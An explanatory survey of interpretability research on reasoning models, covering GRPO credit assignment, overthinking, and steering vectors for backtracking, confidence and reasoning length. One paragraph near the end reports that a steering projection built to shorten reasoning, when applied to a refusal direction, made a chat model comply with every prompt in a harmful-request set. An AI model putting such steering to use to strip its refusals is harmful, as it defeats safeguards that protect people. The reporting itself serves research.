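# How interpretability research on reasoning models feeds into their efficiency and training

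## Reasoning models, their costs and the question of spillover

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Given a competition maths problem, it writes hundreds or thousands of words of working, in which it may try an approach, abandon it, start again and check the result. This working is called the reasoning trace. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples of reasoning models.

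Interpretability research studies how a trained model arrives at its outputs. Many of the people who do it are motivated by safety and want to know what a model is doing before anyone relies on it. Since 2025, researchers have applied interpretability to reasoning models and found internal directions, sentences, tokens and components that govern how these models check their work, how long they reason, and when they backtrack, or abandon an approach or conclusion partway through a reasoning trace. Other researchers have used such findings to shorten reasoning, save memory and change training. Work done for understanding or safety may therefore also make models cheaper or more capable, a contribution called spillover. Judging the size of the spillover requires knowing how developers make reasoning models and where the costs arise.

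### Two ways to make a reasoning model

In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses, each response receives a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers of chat models had usually taken the score from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on open training recipes, replaced the reward model with an automatic check and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The check can compare the final answer with a reference answer or run the model's code against tests.

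In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used such a simple signal to train a base model that had no supervised training on worked solutions. A maths response earned 1 if its answer matched the reference and 0 if it did not, plus a reward for placing the reasoning between the right tags. The reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, the resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Its responses grew steadily longer, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more common, although nobody had asked the model to backtrack. However, the base model had already seen a good deal of reasoning text in pretraining, so reinforcement learning had existing patterns of reasoning to select from.

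R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek added supervised training and further reinforcement learning to produce R1 itself.

The other route is SFT distillation, supervised training of one model on traces written by another. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 samples, including some 600,000 reasoning traces, and trained smaller open models to reproduce them. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares the two routes for small and mid-sized models. In DeepSeek's tests, a distilled model averaged 71.55 across benchmarks, while a counterpart trained only with reinforcement learning averaged 58.45. Mistral found a much smaller gap, 60.71 against 58.91. Distillation scored higher in both comparisons, but the size of its advantage evidently depends on the training recipe.

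How a model learned to reason matters for interpretability, because many experiments use the small distilled versions of R1, which are convenient to study. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning often keep reasoning even when told to skip straight to the answer, while distilled models comply. A finding about a distilled model may therefore not hold for one trained with reinforcement learning.

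### GRPO and the problem of credit

A reward of 1 means little on a question that the model nearly always gets right. Training algorithms therefore work with the advantage, which is how much better a response does than the expected result from the same starting point. An older algorithm, PPO, estimates that expectation with a second network about as large as the model in training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek later used for R1. GRPO samples a group of G responses to the same question and compares each reward with the others:

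A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct response gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. (These figures use the population standard deviation; code that uses the sample version gives +1.62 and −0.54.) A correct response counts for more when successes are rare. It would get +2.65 if it were the only correct one of the eight, and +0.38 if it were one of seven. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the answers provide no signal.

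Training then makes the tokens (the words and word fragments a model writes) more likely in responses with a positive advantage and less likely in the rest, with limits on how much one update can change the model.

Plain GRPO gives every token in a response the same value. A correct trace may contain the step that solved the problem, two dead ends and four needless re-checks, and every token gets +1.73. A wrong trace gets −0.58 throughout, even if its first half is sound. Plain GRPO therefore leaves unsolved the problem of credit assignment, which is deciding which parts of a response the reward should strengthen or weaken. *DeepSeekMath* already included a variant in which a separate model scored each step.

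Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, studied how uniform credit affects trace length. They trained a small model with GRPO and located the first sentence at which a program could extract a correct answer. As training went on, words associated with checking became more frequent both before and after that sentence. For the same question, successful responses also repeated their answers more often than unsuccessful ones, so GRPO was rewarding the repetition along with the correct answer.

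Their remedy cuts a successful trace soon after the verified answer and trains the model to prefer the shortened version. On three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, this reduced reasoning to 72% to 78% of its original length. Average accuracy rose slightly on two of them and dropped by about one point on the largest. A simple length penalty, tested for comparison, reduced traces only to 94% to 98% of their original length. *Know When to Stop* (2026) has the same aim and assigns credit to segments of a trace to achieve it.

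### What long traces cost

Providers charge by the token. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one request. API users do not see these tokens, but OpenAI bills them as output. In the guide's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. Output tokens also cost more than input tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists that model at $40 per million output tokens and $8 per million input tokens. At that output price, a 10,000-token reasoning trace costs 40 cents and a 300-token answer about one cent.

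Long traces also take time and memory. A model writes one token at a time and stores attention data for each in the key-value cache, which grows with the trace. The trace also counts towards the context window, the limit on how much text a model can handle at once. OpenAI advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens at first, because a model can run out of tokens before it writes any visible answer, and the customer still pays.

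Shorter traces would also save money in training, where the model generates many responses at each step. Each step of R1-Zero's training used 16 responses to each of 32 questions. The limit was at first 32,768 tokens per response, so a step could use up to 16.8 million tokens.

### Overthinking

Reasoning models sometimes overthink, meaning they continue to reason after further text no longer improves the answer. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that R1 does this on simple questions, and later work has quantified it.

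Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, gave 963 questions in maths, science and programming to six open models and collected 16 traces per question from each. They cut every trace at intervals of roughly 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times from each cut, which yields a curve of accuracy against length. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first peaked. Accuracy at the end of the trace was 9.03 percentage points below that peak.

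The peak can be identified only in hindsight, and picking the highest of many noisy estimates overstates it. The 9.03 points are better read as an upper limit on what perfect stopping could recover than as an easily achievable gain. Another measure avoids this problem by counting the tokens a model generates after it first reaches the answer it will eventually give, right or wrong. By that measure, *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens were surplus across five models.

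More wasted text does not necessarily mean a larger loss of accuracy. On a standard set of maths problems, Guan and colleagues found that 78.8% of tokens came after the peak, but the loss was only 1.83 points. On graduate-level science questions, the share was smaller, at 61.4%, but the loss was 16.98 points. Those questions are multiple choice, so some of the early peaks may be lucky guesses. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates verbose overthinking, which leaves a correct answer unchanged, from harmful overthinking, in which the model reaches a correct answer but changes it to a wrong one after further reasoning. Removing verbose overthinking saves money, while removing harmful overthinking makes the model more accurate and therefore more capable.

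### Looking inside a model

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer the token has an activation, a vector of numbers that holds what the model has computed about the text up to that point. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to every earlier token and draws most on those with the largest weights, so the weights indicate which parts of a trace the head is using.

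A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, made one for backtracking in distilled versions of R1. They averaged the activations around passages where the model backtracks and subtracted the average over the whole dataset. Adding the resulting vector while the model generates text produces more backtracking and subtracting it produces less, which is evidence that the direction has a causal effect on the behaviour.

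A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. *ROM* (2026), for example, describes a detector that monitors activations as the model writes and estimates the probability that the model has begun to overthink. The training labels mark where the first correct solution in a trace ends. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

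Both tools require someone to decide in advance which property to look for, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a network that learns a dictionary of features and reconstructs each activation from a small fraction of them. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages in which it is active.

### What counts as interpretability

Steering vectors, probes, SAEs and the study of attention heads all require access to a network's internals. Much of the recent work on reasoning is done without that access.

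One alternative is to resample text. A researcher cuts a trace at some point or replaces a sentence, lets the model continue from there many times, and compares the final answers. Guan and colleagues obtained their accuracy curves this way. The method takes a lot of computation, and their measurements involved 70.5 billion reasoning tokens.

The other is token statistics, meaning the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. When these are spread over many candidates, the model is uncertain at that position and token entropy is high. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) is an example of research that uses such statistics. Algorithms such as GRPO already compute the probabilities of the tokens they train on, so these statistics require little extra computation.

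Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether resampling and token statistics belong to interpretability. Both can identify the part of a trace that made a difference, which is a form of explanation, but they don't examine the network's internals. An engineer might well record token probabilities just to debug a training run. The choice of definition affects conclusions about spillover. A narrow definition includes only methods built on activations, attention or weights. A broad one also includes methods that use sentence importance or token entropy to decide what reinforcement learning should reward, which gives interpretability a more direct route to capability.

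### Spillover as a chain of three links

Spillover requires a finding about how models reason, a method that uses the finding, and the adoption of that method in real systems. Each of these needs its own evidence. This matters for the debate over publishing interpretability research, because a finding doesn't speed anything up unless it leads to a working method.

The best evidence for the finding is an intervention that changes behaviour as predicted, repeated on models of different sizes and on both distilled models and models trained by reinforcement learning.

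It is hard to establish that a method depends on an interpretability finding, because a paper may cite the finding as motivation and then describe a technique that would work equally well without it. Comparing the method with a black-box method, which uses only a model's inputs, outputs and rewards, helps to test this. Wei and colleagues removed roughly a quarter of the reasoning text with an answer parser, a checker and a modified training objective, without reading activations. If a steering method shortens reasoning by a similar amount, that alone does not prove that interpretability supplied something engineers lacked.

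Showing that companies have adopted a finding requires different evidence, such as technical reports, code in widely used software, or statements by the companies that train and serve models. OpenAI lets customers choose how much effort a model spends on reasoning, with settings on some models that run from "none" to "xhigh". Control over trace length clearly has commercial value. But OpenAI's guide does not explain how the company built that control, so the feature cannot count as adoption of any particular finding. A company's silence also does not show that its engineers have ignored the research.

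## Activation directions for backtracking and verification

Activation directions are among the easiest interpretability findings about reasoning models to apply, because adding a vector to a model's activations requires no retraining. How useful a direction is depends on what it represents. A vector that only makes a model write "Wait" more often is less useful than one tied to the model's estimate of its own progress, which could show when further reasoning is worth the compute.

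### How researchers extract a backtracking vector

To make their steering vectors, Venhoff and colleagues first read 100 traces from R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without a long reasoning trace. They chose six behaviours: restating the task, deduction, recalling knowledge, testing examples, expressing uncertainty and backtracking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote 500 tasks in ten categories, distilled R1 models answered them, and GPT-4o labelled the passages of each trace by behaviour.

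The next step was to compute a candidate vector for each behaviour at every layer, as a difference of means:

u = (1/|D₊|) Σ ā(p) − (1/|D₋|) Σ a(p)

The first sum runs over D₊, the traces that contain the behaviour, and ā(p) is the average activation over the labelled passages of trace p. This average includes the token just before each passage, where the model turns to the new behaviour. The second sum runs over D₋, the whole dataset. Venhoff and colleagues rescaled every vector to the length of the average activation at its layer to make the vectors comparable in strength.

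A vector from one layer may affect the output far more than a vector from another. The direct way to find out is activation patching: add the vector at one layer and measure how much the probabilities of the next token change. Doing this for every vector and passage takes a lot of computation, so Venhoff and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates the change from a gradient:

ΔL ≈ uᵀ · ∂L/∂a

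L measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved, and the gradient is the rate at which L changes with the activation a. They chose the layer with the largest estimated effect, but skipped early layers where the vectors closely resembled the model's representations of individual words. For backtracking, they chose layer 12 in a Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters, layer 17 in a Qwen-based model with 1.5 billion, and layer 29 in a Qwen-based model with 14 billion.

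They then steered these three models on 50 new tasks and measured the share of tokens that showed each behaviour. Like the backtracking vector, the vectors for uncertainty and example testing could either increase or decrease the corresponding behaviour.

Venhoff and colleagues measured how often each behaviour appeared. They did not report accuracy, and some of their categories, such as creative problem solving, have no single right answer. They used GPT-4o to label the behaviours and acknowledge that it sometimes mislabelled passages. The experiment is good evidence that steering can control a style of reasoning, but it does not show whether steered models reason better or worse, or whether the backtracking vector does more than make certain words more likely.

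### A direction already present in the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) took up the question about words in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They studied the 8-billion-parameter distilled R1 and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and changed the method in two ways. They took activations from 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked, usually around the start of the preceding sentence, and they computed two vectors from the same traces, one from each model's activations.

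The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Adding either vector triggered backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the base model. Fine-tuning had apparently connected an existing representation to a new behaviour. Later work used this idea to build a hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model.

The base model's layer-10 vector must trigger backtracking through the processing in later layers, because it does not directly promote "wait" or "but" as the next token. Ward and colleagues tested this by multiplying the vector by the matrix that turns a model's final activation into token scores, which shows which tokens the vector promotes. Vectors from later layers did promote these words but were worse at triggering backtracking. Ward and colleagues also tried adding the average activation, random noise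 and vectors for other behaviours. All of these had much weaker effects, although noise alone made "Wait" somewhat more common.

The direction alone does not explain backtracking. When Ward and colleagues used it as a probe, it was active throughout a trace, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. They suggest the direction is one of several signals that act together.

The researchers' measure of success was also a count of words such as "wait" and "hmm". Without steering, GPT-4o classed 63% of the sentences flagged by keyword as backtracking. At the highest steering strength in that comparison, it classed only 48% that way, so some of the extra "waits" were probably not real changes of approach. The researchers themselves classed about 83% of flagged sentences as backtracking. All of these results come from one distilled model.

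### How a model checks an answer

Verification is easier to trace when the prompt contains the right answer. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used the R1-Zero recipe to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, one solution is 40 × 14 / 20. The trained model lists its attempts and marks each one as working or not, so the researchers could examine its activations at a consistent point.

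Probes at that point distinguished correct attempts from incorrect ones with more than 90% accuracy at most layers. Adding the probe's direction to the activations made the model label a wrong attempt as correct or a correct one as wrong.

Lee and colleagues then looked for the components responsible. When the model reached a correct answer, 33 of its 576 attention heads put at least 10% of their attention on the target number in the prompt. Disabling as few as three of these heads stopped the model from recognising correct answers. Disabling later components that promote words such as "success" made the model less certain but did not change its verdict. This suggests that attention heads first bring in information about the target, and later layers then turn the result into words.

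Other small sets of heads also worked, so the three heads are not the whole circuit. The researchers found similar components in the base model and in a 14-billion-parameter distilled R1. However, few real problems state the answer in the question, so a model usually has no target to compare its result with and needs another basis for ending its reasoning.

### Confidence and commitment

One candidate is confidence. Venhoff and colleagues had noticed that their vectors for uncertainty and backtracking pointed in partly the same direction. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied this link at answer proposals, sentences where a model states an answer and could plausibly stop. They sampled traces from three 32-billion-parameter models on five benchmarks. About 87% of the traces contained only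 one distinct answer, but the models proposed an answer about eight times per trace.

Cheng and colleagues extracted one direction for confidence and one for commitment. To measure confidence, they appended "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" to a proposal and computed an expected score from the probabilities of the digits. The confidence direction is the average activation for high scores minus the average for low scores. The commitment direction is the average activation at final proposals, after which the model stopped, minus the average at earlier proposals.

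In the layers around the best one for steering, the confidence and commitment directions were close to perpendicular, with a cosine similarity that averaged 0.028 and never exceeded 0.122, yet both controlled backtracking. In Qwen3 32B, the probability that a word such as "Wait" came next differed by 0.645 between positive and negative steering along the confidence direction, and by 0.641 along the commitment direction. The confidence direction moved stated confidence by 4.3 points on the ten-point scale, but the commitment direction moved it by only 1.2.

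The words that each direction promotes help explain the low similarity between them. In Olmo 3 32B, the confidence direction promotes "flawless" and "perfected" at its high end and "questionable" and "controversial" at its low end. The commitment direction promotes the tag that closes the reasoning at its high end and connectives such as "However" at its low end. Commitment therefore seems to act as a switch close to the output, and confidence seems to be a broader assessment that affects the switch. The low similarity may also partly reflect where the activations were taken, since the confidence activations come from the end of an added prompt and the commitment activations from the end of the proposal itself.

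Cheng and colleagues measured accuracy as well as trace length. Steering towards confidence from a proposal partway through a trace removed 1,323 tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy. When they steered gently from the first token, traces became 8.4% to 20.0% shorter, but Olmo's accuracy on the 2026 AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Waiting for 5,000 tokens before steering recovered most of the lost accuracy but gave up about half of the token saving. They offer this as a proof of concept, and other researchers have used similar directions to build methods specifically for saving tokens.

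Steering shows that a direction can control backtracking, but the direction may not do so when the model runs normally. Without steering, activation along the confidence direction correlated with commitment in Olmo (0.49) and Qwen (0.64), both trained with reinforcement learning. In the distilled R1 model the correlation was zero, although activation along the direction still tracked the probability of a backtracking word. This difference supports the caution about generalising from distilled models.

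### The value axis

Confidence in an answer is close to the broader concept of value, which in reinforcement learning means the reward a system can expect from its current position. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for an internal representation of value in Qwen3-8B. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. To compute the axis, they took the first paragraph written after the player had worked out the rule and found the point where it satisfies the rule. The axis is Qwen's average activation after that point minus its average activation before it.

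The axis separated text before that point from text after it almost perfectly on rules held out from the construction. It also transferred to competition maths. Activation along the axis was lower in traces that contained backtracking and dropped sharply just before the model backtracked. The model backtracked less when steered towards high value and more when steered towards low value.

The axis is a weaker guide to whether the work is correct. Jiang and colleagues compared 225 correct programs with damaged copies. The axis separated the two well when the copies had shuffled lines, but much less well when they had logical bugs.

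Training can also shift the axis for reasons unrelated to correctness. The researchers trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit". The preferred word then scored highest among the options in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. When they told such models to use the preferred word in variable names, the models wrote code with fewer comments, as they did when steered towards high value. The axis seems to reflect expected approval, which often, but not always, coincides with being on the right track.

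For credit assignment, PPO trains a second network to estimate value partway through a response. A reliable estimate inside the model could make that network unnecessary, but the results on buggy code and favourite words are reasons to doubt that this axis is reliable enough. Jiang and colleagues instead suggest using it for safety, to audit a model's goals without relying on the model's own reports. Most of their evidence comes from one model, and they caution that an axis built from synthetic games may include quirks of those games.

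### Features from sparse autoencoders

*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used an SAE to look for behaviours that nobody had defined in advance. The SAE had 2,048 features and was trained, without labels, on the activations of a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 at sentence breaks. The researchers then used labels from GPT-5 to identify which features accompanied backtracking and which accompanied reflection, or re-examining earlier steps. The two groups overlapped considerably. Steering with the reflection features could lower the average number of reflection steps on the 2025 AIME from 90.5 to 58.6 or raise it to 166.9, depending on direction and strength.

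Zhang and colleagues found another vector by searching for features that reduce token entropy. It cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9, while accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, or one question in 30. This supports the link Cheng and colleagues found between confidence and backtracking. But Zhang and colleagues intervened at the model's last layer, after which only the conversion to token scores remains. A vector added there can work only by changing which token comes next, and sentences that had opened with "Wait" tended to open with calculations instead. Their vector is therefore weaker evidence of an abstract representation than the layer-10 vector of Ward and colleagues.

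In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) looked for features that affect the probability of the word "wait" just before it appears. They used a crosscoder, a kind of SAE trained on two models together, here the distilled Llama and its base. They selected the 50 features, out of 32,768, that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it. Strengthening many of the first group just produced repetitions of "wait". The second group was more varied and included features for restarting from an earlier step, expressing uncertainty and wrapping up.

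They also tested four features on 100 maths problems, where the unsteered model scored 81%. The model scored between 79% and 84% when steered with each of three features that suppress "wait", and 61% with one that promotes it. All four features made the typical trace 21% to 45% longer. A feature that makes "wait" less likely can evidently still lengthen the reasoning, so the word is a poor indicator of trace length.

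*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Researchers often identify reasoning features by comparing activations on reasoning traces with activations on ordinary text, but the two also differ in vocabulary. Ma and colleagues took the top 100 candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into ordinary web text. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded. For 248 of the rest, they had Gemini 3 Pro write non-reasoning text meant to activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning meant not to activate it. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

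They also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose an activation on reasoning text has the form

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is a fixed cue, such as the presence of "wait", and g is everything else about the reasoning, spread randomly over many other directions. SAE training penalises active features. In the simplified model, a penalty of strength λ reduces every coefficient by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. Let a and b both equal 1, with 100 other directions and λ = 0.6. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.7. The remaining coefficients have a typical size of only 0.1, so a cut-off of 0.3 removes almost all of them. The SAE keeps the word and loses most of the reasoning.

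The test is strict because it requires a single feature to track reasoning in general, whatever the wording, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the information may be spread over many features. Although they did not look specifically for backtracking features, a feature that activates on reasoning text needs a test like theirs, or like the one Ward and colleagues ran, before anyone concludes that it represents more than vocabulary.

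### Frequent behaviours and correct answers

Even a direction that truly controls backtracking is valuable for capability only if backtracking affects the answer. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models, using 15,282 responses from 15 models on six benchmarks. GPT-4o marked which behaviours each response contained, and the researchers calculated what they call the lift of each behaviour b:

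Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

Pooled lift can mislead, because models write more doubts and self-corrections on hard questions, which they also get wrong more often. Nyandwi and colleagues controlled for difficulty by sampling eight responses from Qwen3-4B to each of 250 maths problems and comparing responses to the same problem.

| Behaviour | Share of responses, reasoning models | Share of responses, comparison models | Pooled lift, text-only models (points) | Same-question difference, reasoning mode (points) |
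|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Hypothesis testing | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 | +0.6 |
| Confidence calibration | about equal | about equal | +79.6 | +30.5 |

Reasoning models express uncertainty much more often, but this has almost no relation to accuracy when the question is held constant. Self-correction's relation to accuracy is considerably more favorable with the question held constant than in the pooled figures. The very high lift for calibration, meaning confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning, is somewhat suspect because GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labeled the responses. It could easily have labeled a confident response overconfident because the answer was wrong. Nyandwi and colleagues stress that all of these figures are correlations.

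Self-correction helped most after a failure. Among responses with at least one detected failure, those that contained self-correction were correct 39 percentage points more often than those that didn't. The overall benefit may shrink as models improve. In one family of vision-language models, it fell from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion. A vector that suppresses backtracking everywhere would remove both redundant checks from correct traces and the corrections that rescue incorrect ones. Its effect on accuracy should therefore depend on how often the model goes wrong and when the steering starts. This is consistent with the accuracy loss that Cheng and colleagues saw on AIME when they steered from the first token.

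## Shortening reasoning by steering activations

To shorten traces without losing useful corrections, researchers must decide which activations to contrast, and where, when and how strongly to intervene. Several methods remove 20–40% of the tokens on standard maths problems with little change in accuracy. Savings are usually smaller on harder problems, where one of the more careful tests found a clear drop in accuracy.

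### Predicting length before reasoning starts

In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations can be used to predict, before it writes its first reasoning token, how long it will reason. They recorded the activation at the tag that opens the reasoning and trained a linear probe to predict the number of reasoning tokens, using competition math problems from the MATH dataset. On held-out questions, predicted and actual lengths correlated above 0.8 for models ranging from small distilled versions of R1 to Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

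Harder questions get longer traces, so a probe could predict trace length well just by detecting difficulty. Sheng and colleagues therefore looked for a direction in the activations that they could manipulate. They subtracted the average activation for level-1 questions from the average for each harder level. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities around 0.99, and their length grew with difficulty.

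Subtracting the average of these vectors from the model's activations shortened the reasoning but not the final answer, and it usually lowered accuracy. Adding a moderate amount raised the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1's score on the 2024 AIME from 50.42% to 55.00%. The direction clearly influences reasoning length, whether or not "planning" is the right word for what the model does. But subtracting it is a poor way to save tokens, because it in effect makes a hard question look easy to the model.

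### Turning a direction into a method

Like the backtracking vectors, most efficiency methods start from a difference between average activations, but they compare different kinds of text. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares questions on which all five of a model's responses ran to 16,000 tokens without finishing with questions on which all five stayed under 1,000. *Reflection Steering* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares reflective passages with other passages. Length is easy to measure, but it reflects difficulty and verbosity as well as checking. Reflection is closer to the behaviour that researchers want to reduce, but they have to label it, often by searching for words such as "Wait".

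There are two common ways to apply the direction. The simpler one adds a fixed vector to the activation h:

h′ = h + αv

The other removes part of whatever already lies along a direction d of length 1:

h′ = h − (1 − α) d dᵀh

Suppose α is 0.7 in the second formula, so the method removes 30% of the component along d. A component of 10 becomes 7, and one of 0.5 becomes 0.35. A fixed shift of −3 would also turn 10 into 7, but it would turn 0.5 into −2.5, pushing an activation with almost no sign of reflection far in the opposite direction. Hu and colleagues compared the two methods on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Removal shortened traces by 20.9%, while adding a fixed shift lengthened them by 27.8%.

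The choice of layers also matters. Hu and colleagues tested each candidate layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B separately and kept 14 of 44. Steering all 44 instead increased token savings by only 1.2 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 4.0 points. Some methods intervene at every token, and others only at paragraph breaks, where the model is about to begin a new step.

### Reflection overlaps with useful reasoning

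The main difficulty is that a reflection direction also captures useful reasoning. Reflective passages differ from others in content, position and trace length, and the difference between their average activations includes all of these. Hu and colleagues used the average activation over all labelled passages to roughly approximate general reasoning. Its overlap with their raw reflection direction was 0.033, compared with 0.0005 for a random direction. When they skipped the step that removes this overlap, the method saved 43.4% of tokens on GPQA Diamond instead of 20.9%, but accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.2%. That drop is only seven questions, so the evidence for the change in length is much stronger than the evidence for the loss of accuracy.

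*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Vitenko examined passages of doubt in 1,000 traces from Qwen3-1.7B and had the model answer before and after each one. In 1.8% of cases the doubt turned a wrong answer into a right one, and in 41% it left a right answer unchanged. Most of the remaining answers stayed wrong. A steering direction built only from the redundant doubts was almost identical to one built from the productive doubts (cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99), so subtracting such a direction can't remove the redundant doubts without also removing productive ones.

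The activations contain some information about which checks are useful. A probe predicted whether a useful check was about to start with an AUC of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Vitenko then switched off the steering whenever the probe predicted a useful check. This saved 20.1% of tokens, less than the 29.5% saved by switching it off at the same share of paragraph breaks chosen at random, and accuracy was no better. Vitenko tried only two selective designs, so others may still succeed.

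In *CATS*, Zhang and Wang also start by distinguishing destructive redundancy, such as drifting logic, from harmless repetition and over-elaboration.

### Cleaning the direction

Huang and colleagues found that increasing the steering strength along their raw direction shortened the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1's traces on MATH-500, a 500-question sample of MATH, but only up to a strength of 1.5. Beyond that, the traces grew longer again, and one response to a simple question degenerated into a long string of zeros. Huang and colleagues concluded that the direction contained noise, meaning components unrelated to overthinking, which strong steering amplified.

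Their remedy relies on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Ten such directions accounted for over 70% of the variance, although activations have thousands of dimensions. Manifold Steering keeps only the part of the steering vector r that lies within these main directions, the columns of U:

r_clean = U Uᵀ r

After this step, token counts kept falling as the steering strength increased. At the chosen strength, the 7-billion-parameter model used 42% fewer tokens on MATH-500, and its accuracy barely changed (from 88.2% to 88.4%).

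PCA removes noise, but it does not separate reflection from reasoning, since both can lie within the main directions it keeps. Hu and colleagues measured slightly more overlap with general reasoning after PCA than before it, at 0.039. The direction that Huang and colleagues used may also partly encode position in the trace, because the activations for long responses come from a "wait" in the middle of a trace and those for short responses come from the start of the reasoning.

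Reflection Steering therefore adds a second step after PCA. If μ is the average activation scaled to length 1, the method removes the part of the direction that points along μ and rescales the rest:

d = (I − μμᵀ) r_clean / ‖(I − μμᵀ) r_clean‖

This reduced the overlap to 0.0004, about the level of a random direction. On the 350 MATH-500 questions that Hu and colleagues had not used to build or calibrate the method, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote 23.4% fewer reasoning tokens and its accuracy rose by 0.1 points. They also tested the method on 500 new problems under a protocol fixed in advance. It saved 21.0% of tokens, above their 10% target. Accuracy fell by 0.60 points, and the uncertainty was too large to meet their criterion of ruling out a loss of more than one point. The method uses a single average as a crude model of general reasoning, but the advance protocol makes the token saving one of the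 better-supported results in this literature.

Efficiency research and safety research share these tools. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed a steering method mainly to stop models producing harmful text, and also used steering to control reasoning length. Huang and colleagues took their projection, developed for shortening reasoning, and applied it to a known direction for refusing harmful requests. Steering with the projection made a Qwen chat model comply with every request in a standard set of harmful prompts, compared with 74% for steering without the projection.

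### Adjusting the steering during a trace

A fixed steering vector shifts the activations in the same way whether the model is uncertain or confident. *Efficient Reasoning with Balanced Thinking* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested constant steering on MATH-500. Steering in one direction saved tokens but reduced accuracy, while steering in the other improved accuracy but lengthened traces, by 147% in one setting on QwQ-32B.

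Their method, ReBalance, changes both the sign and the strength of the vector at each step. It measures a step's confidence from the probability of the model's top choice at each token, averaged over the step. Li and colleagues associate low confidence that fluctuates between steps with overthinking. They associate steadily high confidence with underthinking, in which the model commits to an answer too early. The vector points from the average activation in the second state to the average in the first. At step s, its weight is

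α_s = sign(c_s − τ) · B · tanh(|c_s − τ|)

where c_s is confidence and τ is the threshold for high confidence. B sets the overall scale, which depends on the model and on the state it appears to be in. Suppose τ is 0.9. A step with confidence 0.7 gets a negative weight, which encourages the model to commit. A step with confidence 0.95 gets a positive weight about a quarter as large, for the same B, which encourages it to explore.

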